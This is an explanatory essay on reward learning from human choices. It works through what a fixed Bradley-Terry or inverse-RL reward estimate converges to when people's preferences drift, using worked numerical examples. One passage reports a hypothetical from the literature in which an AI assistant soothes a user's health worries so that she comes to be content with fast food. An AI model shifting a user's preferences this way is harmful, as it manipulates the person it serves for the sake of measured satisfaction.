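# What a fixed reward estimate converges to when the true preferences change over time

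## How a reward is learned from choices, and how preferences change

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what people want from their choices. The program learns a reward function, which gives each option a number, higher for options people want more. An option can be a chatbot's answer, a recommended film, or a robot's whole path through a room. Engineers use reward learning because reward functions are hard to write by hand. For example, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early because their hand-written reward penalised them for playing on.

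Most of these methods fit one reward function to all the data, however long the collection took. The result is a fixed reward estimate, a single set of numbers, even if people changed their minds during that time or the system itself changed what its users like. Because the standard methods rest on a few short formulas, we can work out exactly some of what those numbers describe in such cases.

### From a choice to a number

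The commonest raw material is the pairwise comparison: a person sees two options, A and B, and records which one they prefer. People do not answer the same way every time, so the link between reward and choice has to be a probability. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

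The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Here it turns the difference r(A) − r(B), called the "gap" between the options, into the probability that the person picks A. That probability is 50% for a gap of 0, about 73% for a gap of 1, about 88% for a gap of 2, and about 12% for a gap of −2.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. Statisticians fix the constant by convention, for instance by making the rewards sum to zero, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. They also point out that the model limits which preferences can be represented. Ten options form 45 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but Bradley-Terry determines all 45 from nine free numbers. It cannot represent circular preferences, where A is preferred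 to B, B to C, and C to A.

The Boltzmann-rational model is more general and covers choices among any number of options. In it, a person picks option c with probability proportional to e^(β·r(c)), where the rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the model to comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and even a person switching a robot off, which it treats as a choice between "off" and letting the robot carry on. With two options the formula becomes σ(β × gap), so Bradley-Terry is the case β = 1. Comparisons reveal only the product of β and the gap, so a careful person with a mild preference (β = 2, gap 1) and a less careful person with a stronger one (β = 1, gap 2) both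 pick A 88% of the time.

The model is usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which picks the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable. Suppose a person compares A and B 1,000 times and picks A 881 times. If A's reward exceeds B's by g, the probability of that record is σ(g)^881 × (1 − σ(g))^119. This is highest when σ(g) = 0.881, which gives a gap of about 2. When the reward function is a neural network, no formula gives the maximum, so a computer has to search for it. Bayesian methods multiply the same likelihood by a prior belief about the reward.

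### Where time drops out

Kaufmann and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as a product over N comparisons. The comparisons are numbered but not dated, and a product does not depend on the order of its factors, so shuffling the dates in the record would not change the estimate. A person who chose A all spring and B all summer gets the same fitted reward as one who alternated between them daily.

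A reward learned from choices is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. Raters compare pairs of outputs, engineers fit a reward model to their answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that its outputs score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the underlying assumption that there is one stable probability that people prefer one response to another, and that each label is a noisy sample of it. If that holds, the noise averages out with enough labels. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) adds that training a single reward model on pooled data assumes that people agree with one another and that their preferences stay the same over time.

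Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour instead of comparisons. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) requires the expert's policy, the rule by which the expert picks an action in each situation, to be "invariant w.r.t. time". This condition justifies multiplying the probabilities of the separate actions to get the likelihood. *Showing versus Doing* (2026), a paper on teaching by demonstration, obtains its likelihood from the same condition.

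Mistaking a learner for an expert can badly distort the reward estimate even when the true reward is fixed. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated demonstrators who were still learning to navigate a small grid world. The true reward was one of 25 candidates and stayed the same; only the demonstrator's skill changed. After 181 demonstrations, an observer who assumed the demonstrator was already an expert assigned the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%. Observers who allowed for learning mostly did well, even when they had the details of the learning process wrong.

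Statisticians can model preferences that change over time. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) treats each option's score as a function of time and traces the idea to 1994 work on sports results and to the Glicko rating system for competitive games. Using a fixed estimate is therefore a modelling choice, though mostly an unstated one.

### Kinds of change

Preference drift is a change over time in the reward that generates the choices, whatever the cause. The reward of option a at time t is r_t(a), so the gap between A and B is r_t(A) − r_t(B). Inconsistent answers are not enough to show drift, since someone whose gap stays at 2 still picks B about one time in eight. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, likewise excludes random deviation from drift because the data still come from the same source.

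Žliobaitė illustrates the patterns with a news reader called Kate, who supplies the first three examples here.

| Kind of change | The gap over time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single switch | +2 up to some date, −2 afterwards | Kate gets an assignment on meat prices in New Zealand and suddenly wants news about them |
| Recurring cycle | Rises and falls again and again | Her interest in racing drivers' biographies returns around each race |
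| Steady trend | Moves by a similar amount each week, in one direction | She reads more and more property news as she comes closer to buying a flat |
| Random walk | Last week's gap plus a random step | A taste in music that wanders without heading anywhere |
| Change caused by the system | Last week's gap plus a push that depends on what the system did | A recommender shows so much of one genre that the user comes to like it |

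Researchers who study concept drift, in which the source of the data changes over time, classify these cases a little differently. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes "gradual" drift, in which the new pattern becomes increasingly common until it replaces the old one, from "incremental" drift, which passes through intermediate stages. For a single pair of options, the two can look identical. A person who is equally likely to have a gap of +2 or −2 picks A half the time, and so does a person with a gap of 0.

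A trend and a random walk are also easy to confuse in a short record. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) notes that gradual changes "may or may not be a steady progression". The difference matters greatly for forecasting, because one can extend a trend into next month, but the best guess about a random walk is its latest value. Žliobaitė does not count a seasonal cycle as drift if its timing is known. An analyst who knows the season can give it to the model as an input. A reward model without access to the date cannot use that knowledge, so even a perfectly regular cycle acts as drift for a fixed estimate.

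In the table's last row, the learner changes the preferences it measures. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual model of sequential decisions to rewards that change, and describes a user called Alice. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant was trained to increase her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with fast food. This is an induced preference, meaning one that the system's own actions changed. Collecting the data might have a similar effect, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists how repetitive labelling shifts a person's preferences as an open question.

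A person's reliability can also drift, which is different from a change in their preferences. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records from 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 images in sequence. It identifies 18 whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first half of the session and the second. The images had right answers, so the decline was in something like β. A falling β moves every choice probability towards one half, but as long as β stays above zero, it cannot reverse which option the person picks more often. A lasting reversal therefore points to a change in the reward.

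### One person changing, or different people answering

Few studies directly measure how a person's preferences change. In the most useful one, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analyzed responses from 404 participants who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session. Participants changed their answer to the same comparison around 6–20% of the time, more often when some of the patients' characteristics favored one patient and some favored the other.

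That figure alone is not evidence of drift, since a person with a constant gap of 2 gives the minority answer 12% of the time, well inside the range. Two other findings are stronger evidence. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). For the 153 least stable participants, a model trained on one session also got worse with each further batch of questions in three of four tests. Constant noise would not produce either pattern, but growing fatigue might produce both, and the researchers conclude that choices alone do not show why a person's answers changed. Evidence from existing RLHF datasets is even harder to interpret. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the median annotator in one of them, PRISM, gave conflicting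 scores on more than half of the similar prompts they had rated. The prompts were not identical, however, and this kind of inconsistency may have nothing to do with the passage of time.

A dataset can drift even if every individual in it stays the same. Suppose a company replaces annotators who all have a gap of +2 with annotators who all have a gap of −2. The pooled labels have the same distribution as if a single group of annotators had all switched from +2 to −2. Repeated surveys can have the same problem. *Association between friend gatherings and leisure-time exercise among Chinese adults* uses nine waves of a national survey with different, anonymous respondents each time, so it rules out conclusions about change within a person.

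Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*. Suppose severely ill patients are more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery can change even if the treatment's effect does not. An analyst who cannot observe severity cannot distinguish this from a change in the treatment's effect. Barboza and colleagues do not discuss annotators, but the same argument applies if rater identity replaces severity. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that RLHF datasets often include timestamps, but rater identities are not reliably available. Without those identities, an outside analyst can see that the answers changed but cannot tell whether the raters' preferences changed or the mix of raters did.

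If the data are identical, the fitted reward is the same whether one person's preferences changed or the company changed its staff. But the difference matters a good deal for what one should want from the estimate. After one person changes, the old preference may no longer belong to anybody, whereas former staff still hold it but are no longer asked.

### What "converge" means, and a running example

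An estimate converges if it approaches some value as the data grow. When preferences drift, we also have to specify how the data grow. In the simplest case, the collection period and its mix of dates stay fixed while the number of comparisons increases. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* uses a setting of this sort, with observation times spread evenly over an interval from 0 to 1. With more comparisons, sampling error shrinks towards zero. Any remaining error comes from fitting one reward to choices that reflect several, and more labelling from the same period will not remove it.

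Collecting data for longer changes the mix of preferences in the record. After a single switch, the old preference's share shrinks as collection continues. If preferences cycle, the shares settle to stable values, but under a random walk they may never settle, and then the estimate may have no limit. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that shifts which are independent across raters and time, and centred on a stable preference, act like extra label noise and tend to average out, while a persistent shift in one direction can remain however many labels one adds.

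For example, a person repeatedly compares the same two options, A and B, at a constant rate. For the first three quarters of the collection period, the gap r_t(A) − r_t(B) is +2, and the person picks A 88% of the time. For the last quarter, the gap is −2, and the person picks A 12% of the time. An analyst who doesn't know about the switch fits a single gap to all the choices.

What value does the estimated gap approach as the number of comparisons grows? How far is that value from −2, the person's preference today? And how much reward is lost if a system keeps offering the option the estimate ranks higher? The last two questions need separate answers because the loss depends on which option the estimate ranks first. An estimate of −0.5 would be off by 1.5, but the person would lose no reward in a choice between A and B because it still ranks B first. An estimate of +0.5 would be off by 2.5,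 and the person would lose two units of reward every time the system acted on it.

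## The value the estimate settles on

In the running example, the person picks A 88% of the time for the first three quarters of the collection period and 12% of the time in the last quarter. No single gap produces both figures, so the analyst's model is misspecified, meaning that no parameter values let it reproduce the process that generated the data. Maximum likelihood still returns an estimate. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked whether such an estimate approaches a limit as the data grow, and whether that limit has any meaning. It usually does approach a limit, which is easy to calculate for the Bradley-Terry model but harder to interpret.

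### The closest model available

The theory measures closeness by KL divergence, which expresses how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another. Suppose a person picks A with probability p and a model predicts q. Then

KL = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. If the person picks A 88% of the time, a prediction of 69% has a divergence of 0.10 and a prediction of 12% has a divergence of 1.52.

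As comparisons accumulate, the average log-likelihood per comparison approaches a constant minus the KL divergence between the data and the model. The maximum likelihood estimate therefore converges to the parameter with the smallest divergence, which statisticians call the pseudo-true parameter.

*Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (Fortunati, Gini and colleagues, 2017) traces the result to Peter Huber, who proved in 1967 that the estimate converges even when the model is wrong. Hirotugu Akaike pointed out the link with KL divergence five years later, and White developed the theory further in 1982. Under suitable regularity conditions, including a unique minimiser, the estimate converges to the pseudo-true parameter with probability one. Its distribution around that value approaches a bell curve whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the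 number of observations. If the model is correct, the pseudo-true parameter is the true one.

The theorem assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution. Drifting preferences can still meet this assumption if each comparison falls on a random date within a fixed collection period. The undated answers are then independent draws from one distribution, a mixture of all the preferences the person held during that period, so the theorem applies. Fortunati and colleagues do not discuss drifting preferences, so this application goes beyond their paper. Fixing the dates in advance leads to the same limit, because the average of many independent answers approaches the average of their probabilities.

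Other work handles sequential data that depend on the past. *Feasible Invertibility Conditions for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Observation-Driven Models* (2016) defines a separate KL divergence for each time step, averages them, and proves that maximum likelihood converges to the minimiser of the average. The proof needs conditions on the long-run stability of the data. A monograph by White (1994) covers the general theory and, according to a review by the statistician Shalizi, allows data that are both dependent and heterogeneous. The target of a fixed reward estimate is thus the reward function whose predictions have the smallest time-averaged KL divergence from the choices.

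### The running example solved

The table shows that average for five candidate gaps. The last column weights the first three quarters of the period at 75% and the last quarter at 25%.

| Candidate gap | Predicted share of A | Divergence, first three quarters | Divergence, last quarter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 1.52 | 0 | 1.142 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.328 |
| 0.80 | 69% | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.253 |
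| 1 | 73% | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.258 |
| 2 | 88% | 0 | 1.52 | 0.381 |

The minimum is at 0.80, and a line of calculus explains why. The derivative of the average divergence with respect to the gap g is σ(g) − p̄, where p̄ is the person's choice probability averaged over the period. It is zero when σ(g) = p̄, so the limit is the log-odds of the averaged probability:

g = ln(p̄ / (1 − p̄)).

Here p̄ = 0.75 × 0.881 + 0.25 × 0.119 = 0.69, which gives an estimated gap of 0.80. The average of the person's gaps is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1.0, and today's gap is −2. The estimate is 2.80 above today's gap and ranks the wrong option first.

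Extra data of the same kind barely helps. The standard error of the fitted gap is 1/√(n·p̄·(1 − p̄)), or about 0.02 for 10,000 comparisons, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.76 to 0.84. A million comparisons would narrow it to between 0.798 and 0.806, but neither interval contains any gap the person ever had. Fortunati and colleagues split the expected squared error of a misspecified estimate into a variance and a squared bias, and only the variance shrinks with more data. Measured against today's gap, the typical (root-mean-square) error falls from 2.81 with 100 comparisons to 2.80 with 10,000.

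Analysts who distrust their model often switch to robust standard errors, calculated with the sandwich formula. In this example the formula gives the same 0.02. Even where it gives a different figure, it corrects only the width of the interval, not its centre. *The Statistical Compass* (Cui, 2026) likewise distinguishes robustness of the variance from robustness of the target.

Checking the model's fit would not reveal the problem either. A person whose gap stayed at 0.80 would produce undated answers with exactly the same distribution, so the model predicts the pooled answers perfectly. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, describe a similar case in economics, where a model with a single instrument (a variable that shifts who gets a treatment) can estimate the wrong treatment effect. They call misspecification econometric, as opposed to statistical,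 when the estimate differs from the quantity of interest, whether or not the data contradict the model.

### Why the limit is not the average gap

The fitted gap differs from the average gap because σ flattens out at large gaps. Raising a gap from 0 to 2 moves the choice probability from 50% to 88%, but raising it from 4 to 6 moves it only from 98.2% to 99.8%. Strong preferences therefore affect the pooled choices less than their size would suggest.

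If a person's gap is 4 in the first half of the period and 0 in the second, the average gap is 2. The choice probabilities are 98.2% and 50%, which average 74.1%, so the fitted gap is the log-odds of 74.1%, or 1.05. If the early gap were 10 instead of 4, the average gap would rise to 5, but the fitted gap would rise only to about 1.10. The fitted gap can never exceed ln 3, however strong the early preference, because A can win at most all of the comparisons in the first half and half of those in the second. This shrinkage looks just like the effect of a lower rationality coefficient.

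The difference can be arbitrarily large. Someone with a gap of 200 for 1% of the period and no preference the rest of the time also has an average gap of 2, but picks A only 50.5% of the time, for a fitted gap of 0.02. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) uses the same construction in a proof about groups of people. The proof multiplies everyone's rewards by a large number and adds indifferent people in proportion, so the average reward stays the same while the choices approach an even split. No algorithm can therefore reliably rank options by average reward when the comparisons are anonymous. The same argument, applied to dates instead of people, shows that a time-averaged reward can't be recovered from undated comparisons.

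### Matching total wins

With more than two options, the analyst fits all the rewards together. Let w(i,j) be the share of comparisons that involve options i and j, and let p̄(i,j) be the probability that i wins, averaged over the dates of those comparisons. In the limit, the average log-likelihood is the sum over pairs of

w(i,j) · [ p̄(i,j) · ln σ(r(i) − r(j)) + (1 − p̄(i,j)) · ln σ(r(j) − r(i)) ].

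The derivative of ln σ(x) is 1 − σ(x). Differentiating the sum with respect to r(i) and setting the result to zero gives one equation for each option i, with both sums running over the other options j:

Σ w(i,j) · σ(r(i) − r(j)) = Σ w(i,j) · p̄(i,j).

The left side is the share of all comparisons that the model predicts option i will win. The right side is the share it actually won, averaged over time. Shirali and colleagues derive the same condition for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. They average over types of user instead of dates, but the algebra is the same. When the reward function is a neural network, each internal parameter affects many options, so the condition holds for weighted sums of wins instead of for each option separately.

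For example, A's reward is 4 and C's is 0 throughout, while B's jumps from 0 to 4 halfway through the period. The person compares all three pairs equally often in both halves.

| Pair | Gap, first half | Gap, second half | Observed share won by the first option | Fitted gap | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0 | 74% | 1.32 | 79% |
| B and C | 0 | 4 | 74% | 1.32 | 79% |
| A and C | 4 | 4 | 98% | 2.64 | 93% |

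The total for A is right, since 74% + 98% and 79% + 93% both equal 172%, but every individual pair is wrong. The drift in B has distorted even the estimate of how much the person prefers A to C, although the gap between A and C never changed.

The solution to these equations is finite and unique under a condition that L. R. Ford published in 1957. Fang and colleagues explain that for every way of dividing the options into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten an option in the other. An option that won every comparison would violate this condition, and its estimated reward would be infinite. Bradley-Terry probabilities never reach 0% or 100%, so with enough data the condition holds as long as a chain of comparisons links all the options. If annotators compared one set of options in spring and a separate set in summer, no amount of data would determine the difference in reward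 between the two sets.

Maximum-entropy IRL describes each path τ by a list of feature counts f(τ), such as kilometres of motorway or minutes of waiting. The reward is θ·f(τ), where θ holds the reward per unit of each feature, and the choice among paths follows the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1. The derivative of a path's log-probability with respect to θ is f(τ) minus the expected feature counts under the model. The fitted θ makes the average of this derivative over all the demonstrations zero, so the fitted model's expected feature counts equal the time-averaged feature counts in the demonstrations.

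The estimate need not reproduce anything about the driver's behaviour other than the average. Suppose a driver can choose among routes with 0, 5 and 10 km of motorway. For half the period the reward is +1 per kilometre of motorway, and for the other half it is −1. The driver takes the 10 km route on 99% of the early trips and the 0 km route on 99% of the later ones, for an average of 5 km. The fitted θ is zero, which gives the same average but predicts that the driver takes each route a third of the time, even though the driver took the 5 km route on fewer than 1% of trips.

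### Mixtures, and the effect of the sampling schedule

The fit in the three-option table fails because a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is generally not a Bradley-Terry model. In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for two options equal the gap between their rewards, so the log-odds for A and C must equal the log-odds for A and B plus the log-odds for B and C. The observed shares in the table give log-odds of 1.05 for A and B, 1.05 for B and C, and 4 for A and C, which no set of three rewards can produce.

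Shirali and colleagues prove the general claim with an equivalent test. For any three options in a Bradley-Terry model, the product of the probabilities that 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1 equals the product of the probabilities that 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 3. They then mix two users in equal parts, one with rewards (1, 2, 3) and the other with (1, 2, 4). For this mixture, the products are 0.0478 and 0.0491. The mismatch is tiny even though the users disagree about how much better option 3 is than option 2, so a good fit is weak evidence that preferences stayed the same.

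When no reward function fits every pair, the estimate is a compromise, and the pairs compared most often influence it most. If the person in the three-option example had compared A with C ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted gap between A and B would rise from 1.32 to 1.75, even though neither the person's preferences nor the share of wins in any pair would be different.

The schedule can even decide which option ranks first. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally common types of user. One type rates three responses 6, 1 and 4, and the other rates them 3, 9 and 4. The first two responses appear equally often in the data. When the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses, DPO ranks the second response above the first, but at 4% it reverses that order. They stress that a shortage of data doesn't explain the reversal, since it persists with infinite data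 and complete coverage. One person who held each set of preferences for half the period would produce the same numbers.

Drift adds a complication that a fixed mix of users does not have, because annotators may compare different pairs at different times. Suppose a person's rewards for A, B and C are 4, 2 and 0 in spring, then 0, 1 and 2 in summer. In spring the company collects comparisons of A with B and of B with C. In summer it collects the same number of comparisons of A with C. The pooled record looks like this:

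- A beats B 88% of the time.
- B beats C 88% of the time.
- C beats A 88% of the time.

This is a cycle, even though the person had a consistent ranking in each season. Each option wins half of its comparisons, so the fitted rewards are all equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If the company had collected all three pairs equally in both seasons, the fitted gaps would have been 0.17 for A over B, 0.17 for B over C, and 0.34 for A over C. An analyst who sees only the pooled record might conclude that the person's preferences are circular, when the cycle comes entirely from which pairs the company collected in each season.

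### When there is no limit

The estimate converges under the conditions above if the collection period is fixed. If collection continues indefinitely, convergence also requires the average choice probability to approach a limit.

A fixed reward estimate converges if each preference takes up a stable share of the time in the long run, as in a regular cycle. For example, if a person's reward gap between two options alternates monthly between +2 and −2, the estimated gap approaches zero, even though the person's actual gap was never zero.

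After a single switch, the estimate eventually reaches the new preference, but this can take a very long time. Suppose the running example covers 12 months, nine with a gap of +2 and three with a gap of −2, and data collection continues at the same rate with no further change in preference.

| Total length of collection | Share of old data | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 75% | +0.80 |
| 18 months | 50% | 0 |
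| 24 months | 38% | −0.39 |
| 5 years | 15% | −1.19 |
| 20 years | 4% | −1.75 |
| 52 years | 1.4% | −1.90 |

The ranking becomes correct after 18 months, once the new preference accounts for more than half of the data. The estimated size of the gap takes decades to become accurate, because the remaining error shrinks only in proportion to the old data's share.

If the true gap between A and B grows without bound, the estimate never settles on a finite value. For example, if the gap starts at zero and moves towards B by one unit each month, then after one year the true gap is −12 and the fitted gap is −2.8. After ten years the true gap is −120 and the fitted gap is −5.1. The estimate keeps moving towards B, but more and more slowly, because the data still include the early months, when A won some comparisons.

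Some patterns of preference change keep the estimate from settling. If a person's true reward gap alternates between +2 and −2, and each phase lasts twice as long as the one before, the fitted gap moves back and forth between roughly +0.52 and −0.52 for as long as collection continues. A random walk in the true gap can have the same effect. In both cases, the fitted gap depends on when the analyst stopped collecting data.

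### Is the pseudo-true value worth having?

The estimate is still good enough for some purposes, because the pseudo-true parameter is the best description of the data that the model can give. In the running example, the fitted gap implies a 69% chance of A, which is exactly the right prediction for an answer drawn at random from the archive. Fortunati and colleagues call maximum likelihood a reasonable choice for someone who knows nothing about the true model. Cui agrees that the pseudo-true parameter is the procedure's real target, but adds that one still has to ask whether that target is acceptable.

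Andrews and colleagues examine when the pseudo-true value is acceptable for making decisions. Their decision-maker knows the distribution of the data perfectly, so there is no sampling error, but the decision-maker's model may be wrong. The decision-maker cares about some real quantity, such as the effect of a treatment, and has prior beliefs about how wrong the model might be. Acting as if the real quantity equals the pseudo-true value makes sense if the decision-maker's updated beliefs concentrate around that value.

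Within the class of priors Andrews and colleagues study, this happens only if the decision-maker starts out almost certain that the misspecification is negligible, and still believes it is as small as the data allow after the data have shown the model to be badly wrong. The result fails if the prior changes slightly. They set aside data that do not come from a fixed distribution, but undated comparisons from a fixed collection period behave as if they came from one, so the argument applies here too. For a system that serves people today, the relevant gap is today's. Treating the fitted gap as today's gap therefore requires near-certainty about the point in doubt, that preferences hardly changed.

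They also offer a partial remedy, a confidence interval centred on the pseudo-true value that widens as the model fits worse. Its average coverage is correct for every prior in their class, however wrong the model is. This could help with the spring and summer cycle, where the misfit is obvious. But the interval needs more observed quantities than free parameters, and a single pair supplies only one probability from which to estimate one gap, so the model fits perfectly and there is no misfit from which to calculate a width.

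Suppose the analyst in the running example learns that the person changed their mind once, and that the current preference covers exactly the last quarter of the data. The pooled figure of 69% would fit a person who picked A 92% of the time before the switch and never picks it now. It would fit equally well if they picked A 59% of the time before and always pick it now. Every current probability in between also fits, so even an unlimited number of undated comparisons would leave today's choice probability anywhere from 0% to 100%.

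## Preference change recorded as noise

Suppose a person picks A in spring and B in summer. A fixed reward function gives the same option the higher reward in both seasons, so one of the two choices has to count as a mistake. An analyst who fits a fixed reward to changing preferences will therefore record many of the person's choices as mistakes.

In the running example, the fitted gap of +0.80 ranks A first and implies that the person picks the wrong option 31% of the time, but their actual error rate was 12% throughout. Of those 31 percentage points, 9 come from the first three quarters of the period, when the person preferred A and sometimes picked B by mistake. The other 22, about 71% of the apparent mistakes, come from the last quarter, when the person preferred B and correctly picked it.

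### A low β or a small gap

Comparisons determine only the product of β and the gap, so the analyst can account for this extra noise with either a lower β or a smaller gap. A gap of 2 with β = 0.40 predicts that A wins 69% of the time, and so does a gap of 0.80 with β = 1. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that the same ambiguity affects a reward with several weights, since multiplying every weight by a positive number and dividing β by that number leaves the predictions unchanged.

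In *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, Swait and Louviere (1993) warned marketing researchers that the unit of the utility scale is inversely related to the variance of the errors. Two groups of shoppers with identical tastes can therefore get coefficients of different sizes because one group answers more erratically. If noise is the only difference, one group's coefficients are a multiple of the other's. When the data have dates, the same check can be used to compare periods. Suppose the spring data give a weight of 2 to an answer's accuracy and 2 to its brevity. Summer weights of 1 and 1 could mean that the person became careless, but carelessness alone could not produce weights of 2 and 0.5, because changing β does not alter the ratio between the weights.

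The check works less well when noise and taste both vary in ways the analyst can't observe. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig and colleagues, 2010) examines the suggestion that much of the apparent variation in taste is really variation in noise, and compares models with and without this feature on ten data sets. In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose (2012) argue that the two can't be separated. Variation in the noise level alone makes all the coefficients rise and fall together, but correlated tastes can do the same. They attribute any better fit to the new models' more flexible distributions. Their objection doesn't apply when the analyst ties the noise level to something measurable about the respondent or the choice, or has extra measurements that depend on the noise level. The date of a comparison would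 qualify, but an analyst who lets only the noise level depend on the date may still mistake a change in taste for a change in noise.

Another solution is to measure β separately. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, use a calibration phase in which they tell people what reward to pursue and observe how well they pursue it. Since the reward is known, β is the only unknown, and maximum likelihood can estimate it. They concede that getting people to adopt an assigned reward won't always be practical.

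Calibration doesn't solve drift, however. The calibration reward stays the same, so the person in the running example would show their true reliability, β = 1. The analyst would then rule out carelessness and conclude that the person has a mild preference for A, when they had a strong preference that changed.

### How much a fluctuating preference shrinks

A short formula approximates the size of the effect when the gap fluctuates around a stable average. If the gap is normally distributed with mean m and variance s² over the collection period, the pooled probability of choosing A is the average of σ(gap) over that distribution. This average has no exact closed form, but a standard approximation takes three steps.

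1. Replace the logistic function by the normal cumulative distribution function Φ, which has almost the same shape. The slopes at zero match if σ(x) ≈ Φ(λx) with λ² = π/8.
2. Average Φ(λ × gap) exactly. Φ(λ × gap) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z falls below λ × gap. The difference Z − λ × gap is itself normal, with mean −λm and variance 1 + λ²s², so the average is Φ(λm / √(1 + λ²s²)).
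3. Convert back to the logistic function, which gives σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8)).

The fitted gap is therefore about m / √(1 + πs²/8). For m = 2 and s = 2, the square root is √2.571 = 1.603 and the fitted gap is 1.25. Numerical integration gives 1.24, so the approximation is good enough here. In the table, the average gap is always 2 and only the size of the fluctuations changes.

| Standard deviation of the gap | Time spent preferring B | Share of choices for A | Fitted gap | Fitted β if the analyst assumes a gap of 2 |
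|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2% | 84% | 1.69 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 16% | 78% | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 31% | 68% | 0.74 | 0.37 |

The person's true β is 1 in every row. If the mean and standard deviation grow but stay equal, the fitted gap levels off at about 1.67, because the person still prefers A only 84% of the time.

The formula assumes a symmetric distribution, under which the fitted gap always has the same sign as the average. The formula doesn't cover the running example, where the person changed their mind once, permanently.

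### Why one β cannot absorb the drift

An analyst can treat drift as a lower β and leave the rest of the reward alone if drift shrinks every reward gap by the same factor. This holds for a single pair of options, but generally not when there are several features.

Suppose a person compares chatbot answers that differ in accuracy and brevity. A unit of accuracy is always worth 2 to them. A unit of brevity is also worth 2 on average, but its value fluctuates with a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because the person is sometimes in a hurry. A reward model trained on pairs that differ only by one unit of accuracy or one unit of brevity would assign 2 to accuracy and 1.25 to brevity. It would value accuracy 1.6 times as much as brevity, although the two are worth the same on average. Changing β would rescale both weights and leave the ratio at 1.6.

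This can reverse a ranking. If one answer is a unit more accurate and another is 1.3 units shorter, the shorter answer is worth 2.6 on average and the more accurate one 2.0, and this person would pick the shorter one about 58% of the time. Under the fitted weights, the shorter answer is worth 1.62 and the more accurate one is still worth 2.0, which implies that the person would pick the shorter one only 41% of the time. Adding direct trade-offs like this to the training data would move the weights back towards the truth, by an amount that depends on how many are added.

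The distortion also depends on how far apart the options are. Going from one unit of brevity to two doubles the average value to 4, but it also doubles the standard deviation, so the log-odds of the person's pooled choices rise only from about 1.25 to 1.5. For someone with a steady but mild taste for brevity, they would double to 2.5. An analyst with many comparisons at different distances could look for this flattening even if the choices were undated, but it would also appear if the person cared less about each further unit.

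### Whether a lower β is harmless

One might still argue that none of this matters much in practice:

1. Drift lowers the fitted β and does nothing else.
2. A wrong β leaves the ranking of the options intact.
3. The ranking is all that a system needs from the reward.
4. So drift does no harm.

The claim that drift only lowers β fails in the brevity example because the shrinkage differs between comparisons. It fails more badly in the running example, where today's gap is −2 and the fitted gap is +0.80, so β would have to be −0.40 to reconcile them. The Boltzmann-rational model doesn't allow a negative β, which would describe a person who tends to pick what they like least. The claim holds only in special cases, such as fluctuations around a stable average that affect every comparison equally.

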